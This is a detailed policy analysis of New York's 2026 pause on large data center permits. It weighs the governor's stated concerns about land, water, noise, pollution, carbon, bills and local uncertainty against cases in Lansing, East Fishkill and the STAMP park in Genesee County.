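Data centers use a lot of land locally but very little of the state's total. TeraWulf leased 183 acres in Lansing for a proposed 300 MW project, or about 0.6 acres per megawatt. The building would cover 7.6 acres, about 4 percent of the site, leaving room for roads, electrical and cooling equipment, and open space.

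At that rate, the 1,700 MW that NYISO expects by 2036 would take about 1,000 acres. If developers built all 12,670 MW of large loads in the May 2026 queue, they would use about 12 of the state's roughly 47,000 square miles. Even with three times as much land per megawatt, they would use less than 0.1% of the state. Hochul's phrase "massive amounts of land" is fair for a single site as its neighbors see it, but data centers are not depleting New York's land.

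The effect on farming depends on where developers build. Both of TeraWulf's New York sites are on former coal plant land and replace no crops. A data center on good farmland would probably end farming there for decades, because land covered with concrete rarely returns to farming. Towns can use zoning to steer developers toward old industrial sites, which often have the power lines that data centers need.

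If a data center is to run on new solar power, its land use should include the land for the panels, which can be far larger than the site itself. A 300 MW data center at full power uses 2.63 TWh a year. If each megawatt of solar panels produces 1,500 MWh a year and takes up six acres, matching that yearly use would take about 1,750 MW of panels on 10,500 acres, 57 times the area of the Lansing site. Solar developers prefer flat, open land, and much of that is farmland.

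### Noise

Most of a data center's everyday noise comes from its cooling fans. Dry coolers save water but need many fans, so a data center that uses them can be harder to keep quiet.

Thirteen dry coolers would cool the first phase in Lansing. At full speed they would produce 51 decibels at 1,500 feet, according to the manufacturer. A study that TeraWulf commissioned predicts 43 decibels at the nearest home. Earls and Kreps compare these levels with about 60 decibels for a conversation and 56 inside an office building. They conclude that the data center would be inaudible at the nearest home, because 43 decibels is about the normal background level in the countryside.

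That conclusion is too confident. Two equally loud sounds together are 3 decibels louder than either one alone, and people can often pick out a steady hum from wind and birdsong of the same volume. The countryside also gets quieter at night, and an office is a poor comparison for a bedroom with the windows open.

The noise predictions are also for a project smaller than 300 MW. If TeraWulf uses the same coolers for 300 MW, it will need about 28. That would raise the noise at the nearest home by 3.4 decibels, to about 46, if the distance stays the same. The company now proposes to put the equipment at ground level to limit the noise, and plans to submit new technical studies in February 2027.

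All these numbers are predictions, and the town can't measure whether the site meets its noise limit until the site is running. TeraWulf could measure the sound at Lake Mariner now, but Earls and Kreps say bitcoin mining has made that site noisier than the proposed one should be. A safer approval would set a maximum noise level at the nearest homes, require measurements on quiet nights as well as hot days, and make the operator fix any excess.

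Hochul is right that data center noise can be a serious local problem, including when it keeps people awake. But noise doesn't deplete water, land or clean air, and its effects depend mainly on the fans, how far away people live and the rules the town enforces.

### Backup generators and gas plants

Data centers keep generators, usually diesel, for power failures. Operators also run them regularly to test them. The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles that people can breathe deep into their lungs.

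Routine tests of backup generators add fairly little pollution. If a 50 MW site ran its generators at full power for one hour a month, and they emitted 6 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per MWh, they would emit 3.6 metric tons a year. A day-long power failure would add 7.2 metric tons near the same homes.

Operators could also use their generators to help the grid. If they provided the 1,000 MW of flexibility in NYISO's scenario by running diesel generators for four hours, they would emit about 24 metric tons of nitrogen oxides in one afternoon, quite possibly on a hot day when smog was already bad. Batteries or paused computing would provide the same flexibility without the exhaust. Regulators who reward flexibility should therefore ask how each site will provide it.

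A gas plant that powers a data center every day is a much bigger source of air pollution. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, examined permit filings and other records for 12 large projects across the country that proposed their own gas plants. Together, the projects could emit about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and nearly 6,400 tons of fine particles a year, according to *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026). That averages almost 1,100 tons of nitrogen oxides per project. Plants often emit less than their permits allow, and developers may never build some of these.

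New York already has computing sites with their own fossil-fueled power. Greenidge Generation runs a bitcoin mine in the Finger Lakes on fossil fuel, with room for more than 20,000 computers. The state had denied it an air permit several times, but in November 2025 regulators agreed to let it continue if it reduced its emissions, according to WRVO's *Cryptominers in Finger Lakes region will get a new air permit* (2025). In North Tonawanda, near Niagara Falls, opponents of another cryptocurrency operation won an appeals court ruling. Earthjustice's *Appeals Court Delivers Blow to North Tonawanda Crypto Operation* says the ruling reinforced state agencies' duty to uphold the climate law.

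Hochul demands that companies supply their own power, and these cases show the drawback of letting them use gas to do it. A gas plant on the site would protect the grid but move the pollution next to the data center's neighbors. The Sierra Club wants the state's review to cover such plants as well as grid connections.

The draft scope of that review, published on September 17, includes air quality, water supplies, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs, water and neighborhood* (2026). In readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), Earthjustice and 23 other groups object that the scope is still too narrow because it concentrates on how data centers connect to the grid, and they ask for defined roles for DEC and the Department of Health. They have a point about expertise, since DPS, which is running the review, mainly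 regulates utilities.

### Carbon and the state's climate targets

Smog and particles clear within days or weeks, but much of the carbon dioxide from a power plant stays in the air for centuries. In that sense, emitting carbon is more like depleting a resource than causing a nuisance, because each ton uses up part of what the state can emit and still meet its targets.

The amount of emissions depends on which power plants serve the new demand. TeraWulf says the region's power is nearly 90 percent zero-carbon, and Earls and Kreps put it at about 80 percent in central New York. They argue that the region has more than enough clean power for the first phase. But nuclear plants already run nearly all the time, and central New York sends its spare clean power to other parts of the state. If a data center uses that power, a gas plant elsewhere will usually have to generate the replacement.

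A typical efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh. If gas plants met all the new demand from a 300 MW data center, they would emit about 1.05 million tons a year. If the data center counted its power as the regional mix, 20 percent of which comes from gas, its share would be 210,000 tons. The larger number is a better estimate of how much the data center would change emissions, at least until developers build more clean power than they would have built without it.

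By the same calculation, the 1,700 MW that NYISO expects would use about 14.9 TWh and add about 6 million tons a year. This is an upper estimate because it assumes full power all year and no new clean supply. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's cap should also limit the increase, though it doesn't cover power imported from states outside the program.

Data centers' constant demand for electricity is harder to meet with clean power. A developer can buy as much solar energy in a year as its data center uses and still rely on gas every night. Meeting demand every hour with clean power takes batteries, nuclear or hydroelectric power, or more wind and solar than would cover the yearly total. At the state's technical conference on October 28, presenters assumed that fossil fuels would power data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040, according to Earthjustice in readMedia's *Experts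 and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). Earthjustice has asked for another conference on renewable energy. The solar trade group NYSEIA, whose members would benefit from more demand for solar power, has also told the state that large electricity users could slow its progress on climate.

New York loosened its emissions targets in 2026 at Hochul's urging. The climate law had required a 40 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030. The new budget replaced this with a 60 percent cut by 2040, but only to the "maximum extent feasible and cost-effective," according to *Budget adds funds for environmental work, along with climate law delay* (Tullis and Hughes, 2026). The target of 85 percent by 2050 did not change. Hochul said the Trump administration's hostility to wind and solar had made the earlier deadlines impossible to meet.

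New York still counts emissions from imported electricity, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA*, so it can't lower its reported emissions by powering data centers from gas plants in Pennsylvania. But it no longer counts the emissions released in other states when companies extract and transport the fuel that New York burns. Some of the emissions from a new gas-powered data center would therefore not count against the targets.

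The words "feasible and cost-effective" also weaken the target as a limit on data centers. If data centers raise electricity demand, deep emissions cuts become more expensive, and DEC can argue that the law requires less. Hochul gave carbon as one of her reasons for the order, but a few weeks before signing it, she won changes that made the state's emissions limits easier to relax.

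## Uncertainty for residents and towns

For people who live near a proposed site, Hochul's claim that data centers create "uncertainty" depends on what residents could find out and prevent before she signed the order on July 14. Her example is East Fishkill, a town in Dutchess County about 60 miles north of New York City.

### The one-gigawatt proposal in East Fishkill

The developer Treetop Companies asked NYISO to study whether the grid could serve a one-gigawatt data center on the edge of East Fishkill, according to News 12's *East Fishkill to pass moratorium on data centers* (2026). One gigawatt is more than twice the reliability margin for the whole state in the summer of 2026. Little Beacon Blog's *By Unanimous Vote, East Fishkill Town Board Passes 3 Year Moratorium* reports that Mike Schade, a candidate for the county legislature who lives in neighboring Fishkill, told the town board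 that the site could use as much electricity as about 800,000 homes. That figure is about right for average American homes, but New York homes use less, so one gigawatt would supply about 1.28 million of them.

Treetop, which had been planning a warehouse of more than a million square feet in the town, never filed an application or a site plan there. Residents therefore could not learn how the company would cool the data center or where it would get the water. A one-gigawatt site could use about 6,000 gallons a day with dry coolers or more than 11 million with evaporative cooling.

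People in East Fishkill had particular reason to worry about their wells. Three polluted sites in the federal Superfund cleanup program have affected the area's groundwater, according to WAMC's *East Fishkill passes 3-year data center freeze* (2026). Schade said he had worked since 2004 with residents whose drinking water contained TCE, a cancer-causing chemical. Heavy pumping can draw polluted groundwater toward clean wells, so a data center that took its water from the ground could have done harm even if it discharged nothing.

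Residents also feared higher electric bills. The town had less control over those, because a data center in the next town would raise wholesale prices just as much.

On June 25 the East Fishkill town board voted unanimously to bar data centers over 20 MW until July 2029. Treetop's request was no longer in NYISO's queue when WAMC reported the vote. Hochul signed the order 19 days after the vote, so the proposal and the town's response could have influenced her.

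Hochul made a campaign stop at Fishkill Farms on October 6, four weeks before the election, with Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Pat Ryan. She pointed to a one-gigawatt data center proposal and to concerns about bills, wells and aquifers, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). She promised that data centers would "only go in communities that want them." The farm's owner, Josh Morgenthau, described the pause as time to understand the possible effects on land, water and energy costs.

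It isn't clear whether anyone was still pursuing the project by then. The Rockefeller Institute of Government, a public policy research center in Albany, listed it among the state's pending proposals in July, weeks after WAMC found it was no longer in the queue. The institute may have used an older copy. In April, residents had also seen requests for 150 MW and 800 MW sites in East Fishkill, but the institute's list included only the 150 MW site.

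Hochul was right that people in East Fishkill faced uncertainty, because they had to judge a huge project from a request for a grid study. But the town had blocked the project for three years before she acted. Its supervisor, Nicholas D'Alessandro, told News 12 that the town's zoning did not allow standalone data centers even without the moratorium. He still wanted the state involved, and said the moratorium would give the town time to revise its zoning and wait for statewide laws.

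### How a town reviews a data center

A town's strongest power is zoning, which determines what owners may build on their land. If the zoning excludes data centers, a developer must ask the town to change it or grant an exception, and officials can refuse. If the zoning allows them, officials can attach conditions but have much less freedom to refuse.

That difference mattered to TeraWulf's proposal in Lansing. In 2025 the town board considered a one-year moratorium on large projects, which trade unionists and others opposed, according to Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing debates year-long construction moratorium amid controversy over proposed AI data center*. After months of debate, the board unanimously withdrew the moratorium proposal on November 19, according to Tompkins Weekly's *Town of Lansing drops proposed moratorium on large-scale development*. The zoning board later treated TeraWulf's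 data center as a permitted use under the existing industrial and research zoning, and local groups sued, according to the online inventory *New York Moratoria* (2026). The town board voted for a ban almost exactly a year after it dropped the moratorium, but the ban may not take effect.

Nearby Dryden had already acted in February 2026, when its board defined data centers in the zoning law and prohibited them.

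Large projects also need an environmental review under state law. A local board, often the planning board, usually leads the review and first decides whether the project could cause significant environmental harm. If so, the board issues a "positive declaration," and the developer must prepare a detailed impact statement for public comment. RCBJ reported that the planning board in Orangetown, Rockland County, issued one in July for an expansion proposed by the company DataBank, after months of public outcry.

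Even the size of DataBank's project is in dispute. The company's lawyer said that the expansion would use 15 MW and that the whole site would stay under the 50 MW threshold, so the order would not apply. The Rockefeller Institute of Government listed the expansion at 60 MW, which would put it over the threshold. The larger figure may be the most the company asked NYISO to study, but a neighbor who saw it could easily conclude that the state had paused the project.

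A town board may approve a data center site without controlling how much tax the owner will pay, because tax deals often involve other officials. An industrial development agency, a public body usually run by a county, can reduce a project's taxes to attract investment. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) reports that these agencies have given large data centers breaks on property taxes and on the tax for recording a mortgage. *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax* (Guerra, 2026) reports that Hochul said at the October event she did not want a "single tax break" for data centers. Repealing the state sales tax exemption would not be enough, since local agencies could still reduce property taxes.

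### What companies can keep secret

New York's Freedom of Information Law gives the public access to government records, but one of its exceptions covers trade secrets and other business information whose release would seriously hurt a company's competitive position. A developer might use this exception to keep secret its tenant's name, its equipment or the price it will pay for power.

Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group argues in WAMC's *Will Governor Hochul hit the ‘pause’ button on data centers?* that such exemptions can keep data center contracts secret. He wants permits and contracts made public, along with regular reports on water use and noise. Horner shows what the law allows but gives no example of a New York town that hid a data center contract. Scott cites a national report by Good Jobs First, which campaigns for openness about subsidies. The group found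 that 36 states subsidize data centers specifically and that only 11 disclose which companies benefit.

In East Fishkill, timing was more of a problem than secrecy. The town had no contract or application to release because Treetop hadn't filed one, so a stronger records law would not have told residents anything more.

The Act would give people more information about individual projects than the order does. According to the Rockefeller Institute of Government, developers would have to pay for public hearings before receiving permits, and to disclose their expected energy use, water use, wastewater and tax breaks. The order requires hearings only on the statewide study.

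### Can a part-time board bargain with a large company?

Hochul said at Fishkill Farms that small municipalities, including some with part-time staff, can struggle to negotiate with large technology companies. The planning board in Massena, near the Canadian border, is reviewing a complicated proposal for a 635 MW project with three buildings and 316 diesel generators, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

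A much smaller proposal occupied the town of Oneonta for nearly a year. Eco-Yotta wanted to put AI computers in a barn and use their heat to grow crops. AllOtsego reported that the company's zoning application gave a maximum of three million kWh a year, which averages about 0.34 MW, less than 1 percent of the order's threshold. Public pressure eventually led to a one-year moratorium. Small towns may well need help with such proposals, but the order's pause doesn't help them because it starts at 50 MW.

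Towns have more ways to pay for expertise than Hochul's remark suggests. When a commercial project requires an environmental impact statement, state rules let the board leading the review charge the developer up to half a percent of the project's cost. For the $2 billion data center proposed in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, that could be up to $10 million. Counties can help too. Onondaga County has committed $500,000 to study whether very large data centers are feasible there and set up a task force on their health and environmental effects.

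Those fees depend on a formal application, but a town may need advice well before then. A consultant can tell a board how much noise and water use to expect, but may not know the lowest offer the company would accept. A company considering sites in several states knows far more about its alternatives than a town does.

Refusing a project takes much less expertise than negotiating one. The developer Ranalli had proposed a 300 MW data center on 120 acres in Lysander, near Syracuse. More than 350 people attended the meeting where the town board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium. East Fishkill and Dryden also said no without relying on the order.

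New York has so few hyperscale data centers that there are few finished agreements by which to judge how well its towns bargain. Lansing has at least drawn some concessions. TeraWulf has redesigned its project, and the site's owner has offered to give up its lake permits. But these concessions came after more than a year of organized opposition near a major university, with two Cornell professors assessing the plan, and many rural towns could not count on similar support.

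A town that strikes a poor bargain with a developer could lose a lot of money. A Meta data center in DeKalb, Illinois, paid $31.5 million in local taxes, according to Scott. Beam (2026) reported in *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers* that the Community Investment Framework, which New York published in September, offers towns only suggestions. The Act would instead require developers to pay for a program of benefits for host communities.

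### How many towns have acted

The Rockefeller Institute of Government counted 17 New York municipalities with moratoria or permanent restrictions in July 2026. Cuddy & Feder's *Data Centers in New York Local Moratoria Are Proliferating* put the number at 20 or more at about the same time, excluding two that were pending, but did not list them, so 17 is the safer minimum. Either number is just over 1 percent of the state's roughly 1,500 cities, towns and villages.

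*New York Moratoria* found none in force in April, but it missed at least one, which North Tonawanda had adopted in July 2024 and still had in place. The number did rise quickly over the next three months, as these examples from the institute's surveys show.

| Municipality | Measure | Adopted | Reason or project |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Tonawanda | Two years, then one more | July 2024, extended June 15, 2026 | Conversion of a cryptocurrency site |
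| Dryden | 18 months, then a permanent ban | July 2024 and February 2026 | Proposed data center |
| Lysander | Six months | May 7, 2026 | 300 MW proposal |
| Oneonta (town) | One year | May 2026 | Eco-Yotta's proposal |
| Allegany (town) | Permanent ban | June 2026 | Energy use and loss of farmland |
| Bethlehem | One year | June 24, 2026 | Not given |
| East Fishkill | Three years | June 25, 2026 | One-gigawatt proposal |
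| Clay | One year | Late June 2026 | Growth around Micron's site |
| East Greenbush | Six months | July 15, 2026 | Not given |
| Brookhaven | 18 months | July 16, 2026 | Not given |

Eight of these ten acted before Hochul did, which shows that worry about data centers was already widespread and that towns had a way to respond to it.

Cuddy & Feder, which argues for more data center development, doubts that many of the moratoria would survive in court. Judges ask whether a moratorium lasts for a reasonable, fixed time, serves a valid public purpose and addresses a burden on the public at large, and whether the town followed the proper procedure. The firm thinks many towns are using moratoria as bans and doing little of the planning meant to justify them. It cites no court decision against a data center moratorium in New York, but a three-year pause is probably harder to defend than a six-month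 one. East Fishkill would have a better case if it formed the task force of planners, engineers, utility experts and residents that council member Marianne Flores proposed before the vote.

### If towns can refuse, why should the state step in?

Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY gov race pits old immigration playbook against new outrage* that Blakeman, Hochul's opponent in the election, said he supported local control and opposed the moratorium, and accused her of impeding an economic boom. East Fishkill's case supports his point about local control, because Hochul herself said in May that siting was a local decision, and the town made that decision a month later.

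Hochul's order does not give towns a new power to refuse data centers. *Gov. Hochul touts data center pause as local control* (Harrington, 2026) reported her political promise on July 22 that "nothing goes anywhere unless the locality wants it." A town whose zoning already allows data centers may be unable to turn one down, and some rural towns have no zoning. Endicott, a village near Binghamton, considered a moratorium because some officials feared that its large industrial zone would attract developers.

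Doug Augenthaler, an opponent of a state-backed power line on Long Island, told Harrington that Hochul wanted local control only "when it's convenient for her policies." Hochul answered that data centers are large private enterprises. Her answer distinguishes them from a power line meant to serve the public, but it doesn't make her promise legally binding.

The state still has good reasons to be involved. A town can't protect its residents from a data center that shares their aquifer but is in the next town. Schade, who lives in Fishkill, could speak at East Fishkill's hearing but couldn't vote for the board that would decide. A single town also can't find out what dozens of projects would do to the grid or to everyone's bills. At a meeting in Tonawanda on June 3, some residents asked for a state moratorium so that they could learn how similar projects had affected other places. Their request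 came six weeks before the order and is some of the best evidence that Hochul was responding to a real lack of information.

The order leaves zoning disputes to the towns, as *Hochul defends data center permit pause after Hudson Valley farm roundtable* points out, and a town can still refuse a large data center. But the order may delay some local approvals. If Beveridge & Diamond is right that individual environmental reviews must wait for the statewide study, a town that wants a large data center must wait too, because state law forbids a board to approve a project before completing its review.

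### The uncertainty that the pause created

The order shifted some of the uncertainty from what developers would do to what the state would do. On the day Hochul signed it, a member of her staff told Axios only that the pause would affect projects "to the extent" they still needed discretionary DEC permits. The Rockefeller Institute of Government counted at least 21 proposed sites that the order could affect, fewer than the 30 pending applications Hochul mentioned. The institute warned that its list, taken from NYISO's queue, might omit some affected projects and include exempt ones.

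*What does moratorium mean for future of Kenwood data center in Albany?* (Ashley, 2026) reports that the pause raised doubts about a 180 MW data center planned for the site of the former Kenwood Convent. The developer's plan also includes housing, shops and green space. In Ilion, a village in the Mohawk Valley, another developer wants to clean up part of the former Remington Arms factory and build a 200 MW data center, along with housing and other businesses. It promises more than 274 permanent jobs and 1,000 construction jobs across the whole project. If the data center is meant to pay for the rest, a delay could also hold up the cleanup and the housing.

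Construction workers have the most to lose from a delay. A typical data center employs about 1,500 of them during construction, and studies have found 12 to 30 temporary construction jobs for each permanent one, according to Scott. A worker who expected to start in 2027 can't easily wait for a study with no deadline. Trump predicted that the jobs and tax revenue would go to other states, according to King.

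The pause probably threatens fewer jobs than the developers' totals imply. Many of the requests in NYISO's queue may be for speculative projects that would not have been built anyway. Kenwood's developers had not applied to the city for any permits by early June, so the project was far from certain even before Hochul intervened.

Some towns planned to wait for the state's standards, but their own moratoriums may expire first. Lysander's six-month moratorium was due to expire in early November 2026, and East Greenbush's will expire in January 2027 unless the town extends it. Hochul's office expects the state's study to take until as late as July 2027. East Fishkill has until July 2029, which gives its board about two years to write new zoning if the state finishes on time.

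## Applying the tests to the 500-megawatt proposal in Genesee County

The town of Alabama, in a rural part of Genesee County between Buffalo and Rochester, was already reviewing plans for a 500 MW data center when Hochul signed the order. The developer, Stream Data Centers of Dallas, wants to build it at the Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), a 1,250-acre industrial park beside the reservation of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. The project is a better test of Hochul's reasons than the East Fishkill proposal because residents had site plans, noise models and water figures, while those in East Fishkill had little more than a request for a grid study.

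The Genesee County Economic Development Center (GCEDC), a public agency, owns and markets the park. It also decides on tax breaks and leads the environmental review, so it has to judge the harm that might come from a project it is promoting.

### Two plans in one year

GCEDC designed STAMP for manufacturers. Its 2012 environmental study assumed that factories and related businesses would employ more than 9,000 people there, according to the Town of Alabama planning board's draft *Supplemental Findings Statement* (2026). Investigative Post (2025) reported that the park has struggled to attract tenants despite $100 million in state investment. Its only tenant is Edwards Vacuum, according to Monroe County legislator Barnhart in *Let's Talk About STAMP*.

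The Batavian reported that GCEDC considered three competing data center proposals in early 2025. GCEDC approved Stream's in March and promised jobs paying $80,000 to $120,000 in a press release published in *GENESEE COUNTY/GCEDC Board approves $6.3 billion Data Center in Alabama* (Video News Service, 2025). The Nation and the Sierra Club sued in July. According to a statement by the Nation, published in *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026), GCEDC withdrew its approvals in September, and the two groups dropped the case but kept the right to sue again. In December, Stream applied again with a much larger plan.

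| | First plan (approved March 2025) | Second plan (filed December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 250 MW | 500 MW |
| Floor area | 900,000 square feet | 2.2 million square feet |
| Land | 59 acres | 90 acres |
| Cost | $6.3 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Permanent jobs | 122 | 125 |
| Tax exemptions sought | $471.6 million | about $1.46 billion |
| Exemptions per permanent job | $3.9 million | $11.7 million |

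The last figure is calculated from the two above it, and all the others originate with Stream or GCEDC. Data Center Dynamics reported the power and exemptions for the first plan, and The Real Deal (2026) reported the cost of the second. *State Legislature expected to pass moratorium on new data centers* (Rivers, 2026) reported the land, jobs and exemptions for the second plan, and also that construction would employ 1,200 people for five years.

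The second plan costs three times as much as the first and creates three more permanent jobs. Its investment comes to $155 million per job, nearly three times the $54 million per job that Senator Gonzalez cited for data centers at the signing.

GCEDC told Rivers that the project would bring local governments about $700 million over 30 years. The local share of the tax exemptions is about $732 million, so those governments would give up slightly more than they were promised. But the taxes would not exist if Stream built elsewhere, so the comparison counts against the deal only if Stream would accept a smaller tax break. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would.

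### Electricity

At full power all year, the data center would use 4.38 TWh, or 2.9 percent of the electricity New York used in 2025:

500 MW × 8,760 hours = 4,380,000 MWh

The proposed 500 MW data center would add 1.6 percent to the state's 2025 peak demand. Its demand would exceed the state's reliability margin for the summer of 2026, which is 417 MW. Investigative Post compared the demand with that of 400,000 homes. It would equal that of about 640,000 average New York homes, which use less electricity than the comparison assumes.

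Stream plans to take this power from the grid. The planning board wrote that National Grid, the local utility, had allocated about 600 MW to STAMP, and Stream would use 83 percent of it. The 2012 study projected that the entire park would need 185 MW. The board nevertheless wrote that STAMP's designers had planned for projects with "substantially greater utility demands" than Stream's, which is true of water but not of electricity.

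National Grid's allocation reserves room on its wires but does not add a power plant. In an April letter to GCEDC, published by the Town of Alabama (2026), the Nation objected that Stream had not considered where its 500 MW would come from or how it would affect other customers. The Real Deal compared the demand to roughly 20 percent of Niagara Falls' output, but other customers already use that power. If gas plants supplied all the extra electricity, they would emit about 1.75 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year.

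The planning board's draft describes a new substation for each of the site's two campuses but does not give the cost of the connection. Stream would have to pay for local upgrades, but its share of any high-voltage upgrades would depend on its agreement with National Grid. The PSC's large-load proceeding could change these terms before the site opens.

Mark Masse, GCEDC's president, said in June that the project "would not have any impact on residential utility bills." He said this was already established, but his statement included no calculation. He is almost certainly wrong about supply charges, because a customer this large would raise wholesale prices at least a little. Scaling the Texas estimate down to 500 MW gives an increase of very roughly 55 cents a month for the average New York household. The effect could be larger, because the first data centers in that model raised prices more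 per megawatt than later ones did.

National Grid's customers might save that much or more on delivery if Stream paid more than the cost of serving it. Masse could then be right about their total bills, but not about the bills of other utilities' customers.

The project also bears on Hochul's wish to save power for companies like Micron. Stream would leave about 100 MW for the rest of STAMP, a park that GCEDC designed for 9,000 manufacturing jobs. Investigative Post warned that this could make it harder to recruit other businesses. But STAMP had attracted few manufacturers when nearly all its power was available, so the harm depends on whether more would come if the power stayed available.

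### Water

Stream estimated in its application that the three buildings would use 19,710 gallons of water and produce 9,450 gallons of sewage a day. The water would come from public mains, and the planning board wrote that the site would not pump groundwater once it was running. The estimated water use is less than 2 percent of the million gallons a day that the 2012 study assumed for the park's first phase.

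In the draft, the board described the cooling system as "closed-loop" in the section on utilities but "closed-loop evaporative" in the section on air quality. If the site evaporated water all year, it would use about 290 times Stream's figure.

Stream's figure is plausible only if nearly all the heat leaves through dry equipment. The design suggests it would, since it includes at least 180 rooftop chillers. About 10,260 gallons of the water Stream would use each day would not become sewage, and if all of that evaporated, it would carry away about 0.2 percent of the heat. The word "evaporative" is therefore probably a mistake, but the town could remove the doubt by writing a daily water limit into any approval.

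According to the Sierra Club's *Update on STAMP Data Center* (2026), DEC asked why the site needed 20,000 gallons of water a day for 125 employees, who would use about a tenth of that. Stream's sewage figure is also high, at 76 gallons a day per employee. These may be maximum amounts that engineers used to size the pipes, but Stream should be able to confirm that.

STAMP has no sewage treatment plant yet, so trucks would empty a 16,000-gallon tank that would fill in less than two days. *Proposed STREAM Data Center* (2026), the Town of Alabama's record of public comments, includes one resident's comment to the planning board that the trucks would go to a plant in the village of Oakfield that could not handle significantly more sewage.

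If Stream's figures are right, the site would not drain a regional water system. It would use 7.2 million gallons a year, which fits Hochul's phrase "millions of gallons" but is about what 65 typical American homes use. Filling the cooling loop might take another 1.1 million gallons, if the loop is as large relative to the site's power as TeraWulf's in Lansing.

### Wetlands and the Tonawanda Seneca Nation

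The site would take up 90 acres, or 0.18 acres per megawatt, less than a third of the ratio in Lansing. According to the planning board, nobody is farming the land now. The hydrogen company Plug Power has already disturbed the southern part for its own project. Stream would bring in about 392,000 cubic yards of fill to level the two campuses.

The planning board wrote in its May 18 draft, "There are no wetlands on either Campus." Seven weeks earlier, DEC had found wetlands under its jurisdiction on both parcels, according to the Nation's letter. Both statements could be true if the board meant only the areas Stream would develop, which is all it claimed elsewhere. But DEC decides which wetlands the state protects and can also regulate the land around them, so the board was too quick to conclude that Stream needed no wetlands permit.

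The Nation's objections go beyond wetlands. Its leaders wrote that STAMP lies on land that belonged to the Nation until speculators took it through a fraudulent treaty in the 1800s. Next to the park are the Big Woods, where the Nation's citizens hunt deer and turkey, gather medicinal plants and hold ceremonies. A federal wildlife refuge is less than a mile away, and Stream has confirmed that there are bald eagles on the site. The Nation says noise and light from the data center would drive away animals and disturb hunting and ceremonies.

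Masse said the project would displace little wildlife, but Stream predicted in its application that construction would push deer and turkey off the site and toward undeveloped land such as the Nation's territory. The Nation found that GCEDC's technical team had told Stream to write this, and objected that neither had supplied any evidence.

The Nation has good reason to ask for new field surveys to show which animals use the site, because Stream relied partly on a species list that was nearly 15 years old. Surveys could not settle whether the project would violate the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which guarantees the Haudenosaunee peoples, including the Seneca, the "free use and enjoyment" of their lands. The 2025 lawsuit ended before a judge could rule.

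GCEDC has handled these objections badly. In 2024 it wrote that nothing it heard from the Nation would "change the actual analysis" of effects on the Nation's territory. It later called the dispute a misunderstanding and apologized for any offense, but did not withdraw the statement.

### Noise and backup power

STAMP's noise limits, which date from the 2012 study, are 65 decibels by day and 45 at night at the park's boundary. Stream's consultants predict that the data center will stay below both. Les Blomberg, director of the Noise Pollution Clearinghouse, reviewed their work for the project's opponents and proposed limits of 45 decibels by day and 35 at night for such a quiet area. Most people would hear the 10-decibel difference at night as a doubling of loudness. The town's zoning law bans "noxious" noise but sets no decibel limit.

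Blomberg's more serious complaint was that nobody outside Stream could check the prediction. Stream had not released its model files or a full list of noise-making equipment. Its study also left out low-frequency hum, which can bother people even at modest overall noise levels, and did not compare the data center's noise with existing background noise.

Stream's documents also list both 60 and 66 chillers per building. The extra six would add only about 0.4 decibels. The height of the screens around the chillers could matter more. The chillers would stand on platforms 12 feet above the roof, behind screens 18 feet high. The Nation pointed out that chillers of this type are usually more than 8 feet tall, so they might rise above the screens.

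Some opponents have exaggerated the noise. At a 2025 hearing, a local doctor compared the constant sound of data centers to jet engines, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). Noise at the nearest homes does not come close to that level in any model of this site. Masse said in June that up to three noise studies were under way and that results so far met local limits.

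Accounts of the backup generators differ even more. Masse said each building would have a single propane generator. In April the Nation counted more than 200 structures in the "gen yard" on the site plan and asked whether they would pollute the air. In May the planning board still described petroleum storage tanks for emergency generators.

Stream may have changed its plan by June. But each building would draw about 167 MW, and one generator typically supplies a few megawatts at most. If Masse is right, the generators could keep the lights and safety systems on during a long power failure, but not the computers.

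### What the neighbors could find out

People near STAMP had far more information than people in East Fishkill, but it kept changing. The Nation counted four versions of Stream's plans in a year and a half. GCEDC posted hundreds of pages of revisions about a week before a public hearing on April 16, according to NY Renews' *April 8 Update and Call to Action*. Stream's consultants revised their noise study on April 23, and the Sierra Club believed the public could not see the new version until April 30, days before the planning board's hearing.

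Even the height of the buildings was hard to establish. Stream's acoustics summary put the height at 64 feet, including the rooftop screens. A resident who added up the platforms and screens told the town it was 94 feet. In January, Rivers (2026) had reported in *Today's open house about data center at STAMP will be rescheduled* that the structures would be more than 100 feet tall.

The public still had many chances to object. By the Nation's count, it and its allies delivered more than 17 hours of testimony and 3,500 written comments. The town compiled and answered many of the questions. Residents' main difficulty was that the project's details were not settled when they commented.

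Another uncertainty was whether Stream needed a new environmental study. In a January letter, DEC told GCEDC that the effects of data centers "do not appear to have been adequately addressed" in the 2012 study and recommended a supplement. The planning board's draft concluded that no further review was necessary, but parts of it were unfinished, since its opening pages still recorded a 2023 vote on Edwards Vacuum. If GCEDC approves the project without a supplement, the Nation and the Sierra Club could sue again, and DEC's letter would be strong evidence for them.

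Hochul's promise that data centers would go only where communities want them also left unclear whose consent counted when the host county's development agency wanted a project and its neighbors did not. Masse called the Legislature's proposed moratorium an "egregious infringement on our local decision-making rights." But the Nation and neighboring Orleans County would have no vote on the project. Both had asked DEC to lead the environmental review instead of GCEDC, and DEC declined.

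### Did the order stop the project?

Masse said on June 3 that construction could start "in a matter of weeks" if local governments approved it. Six weeks later, the order probably put an important state permit on hold.

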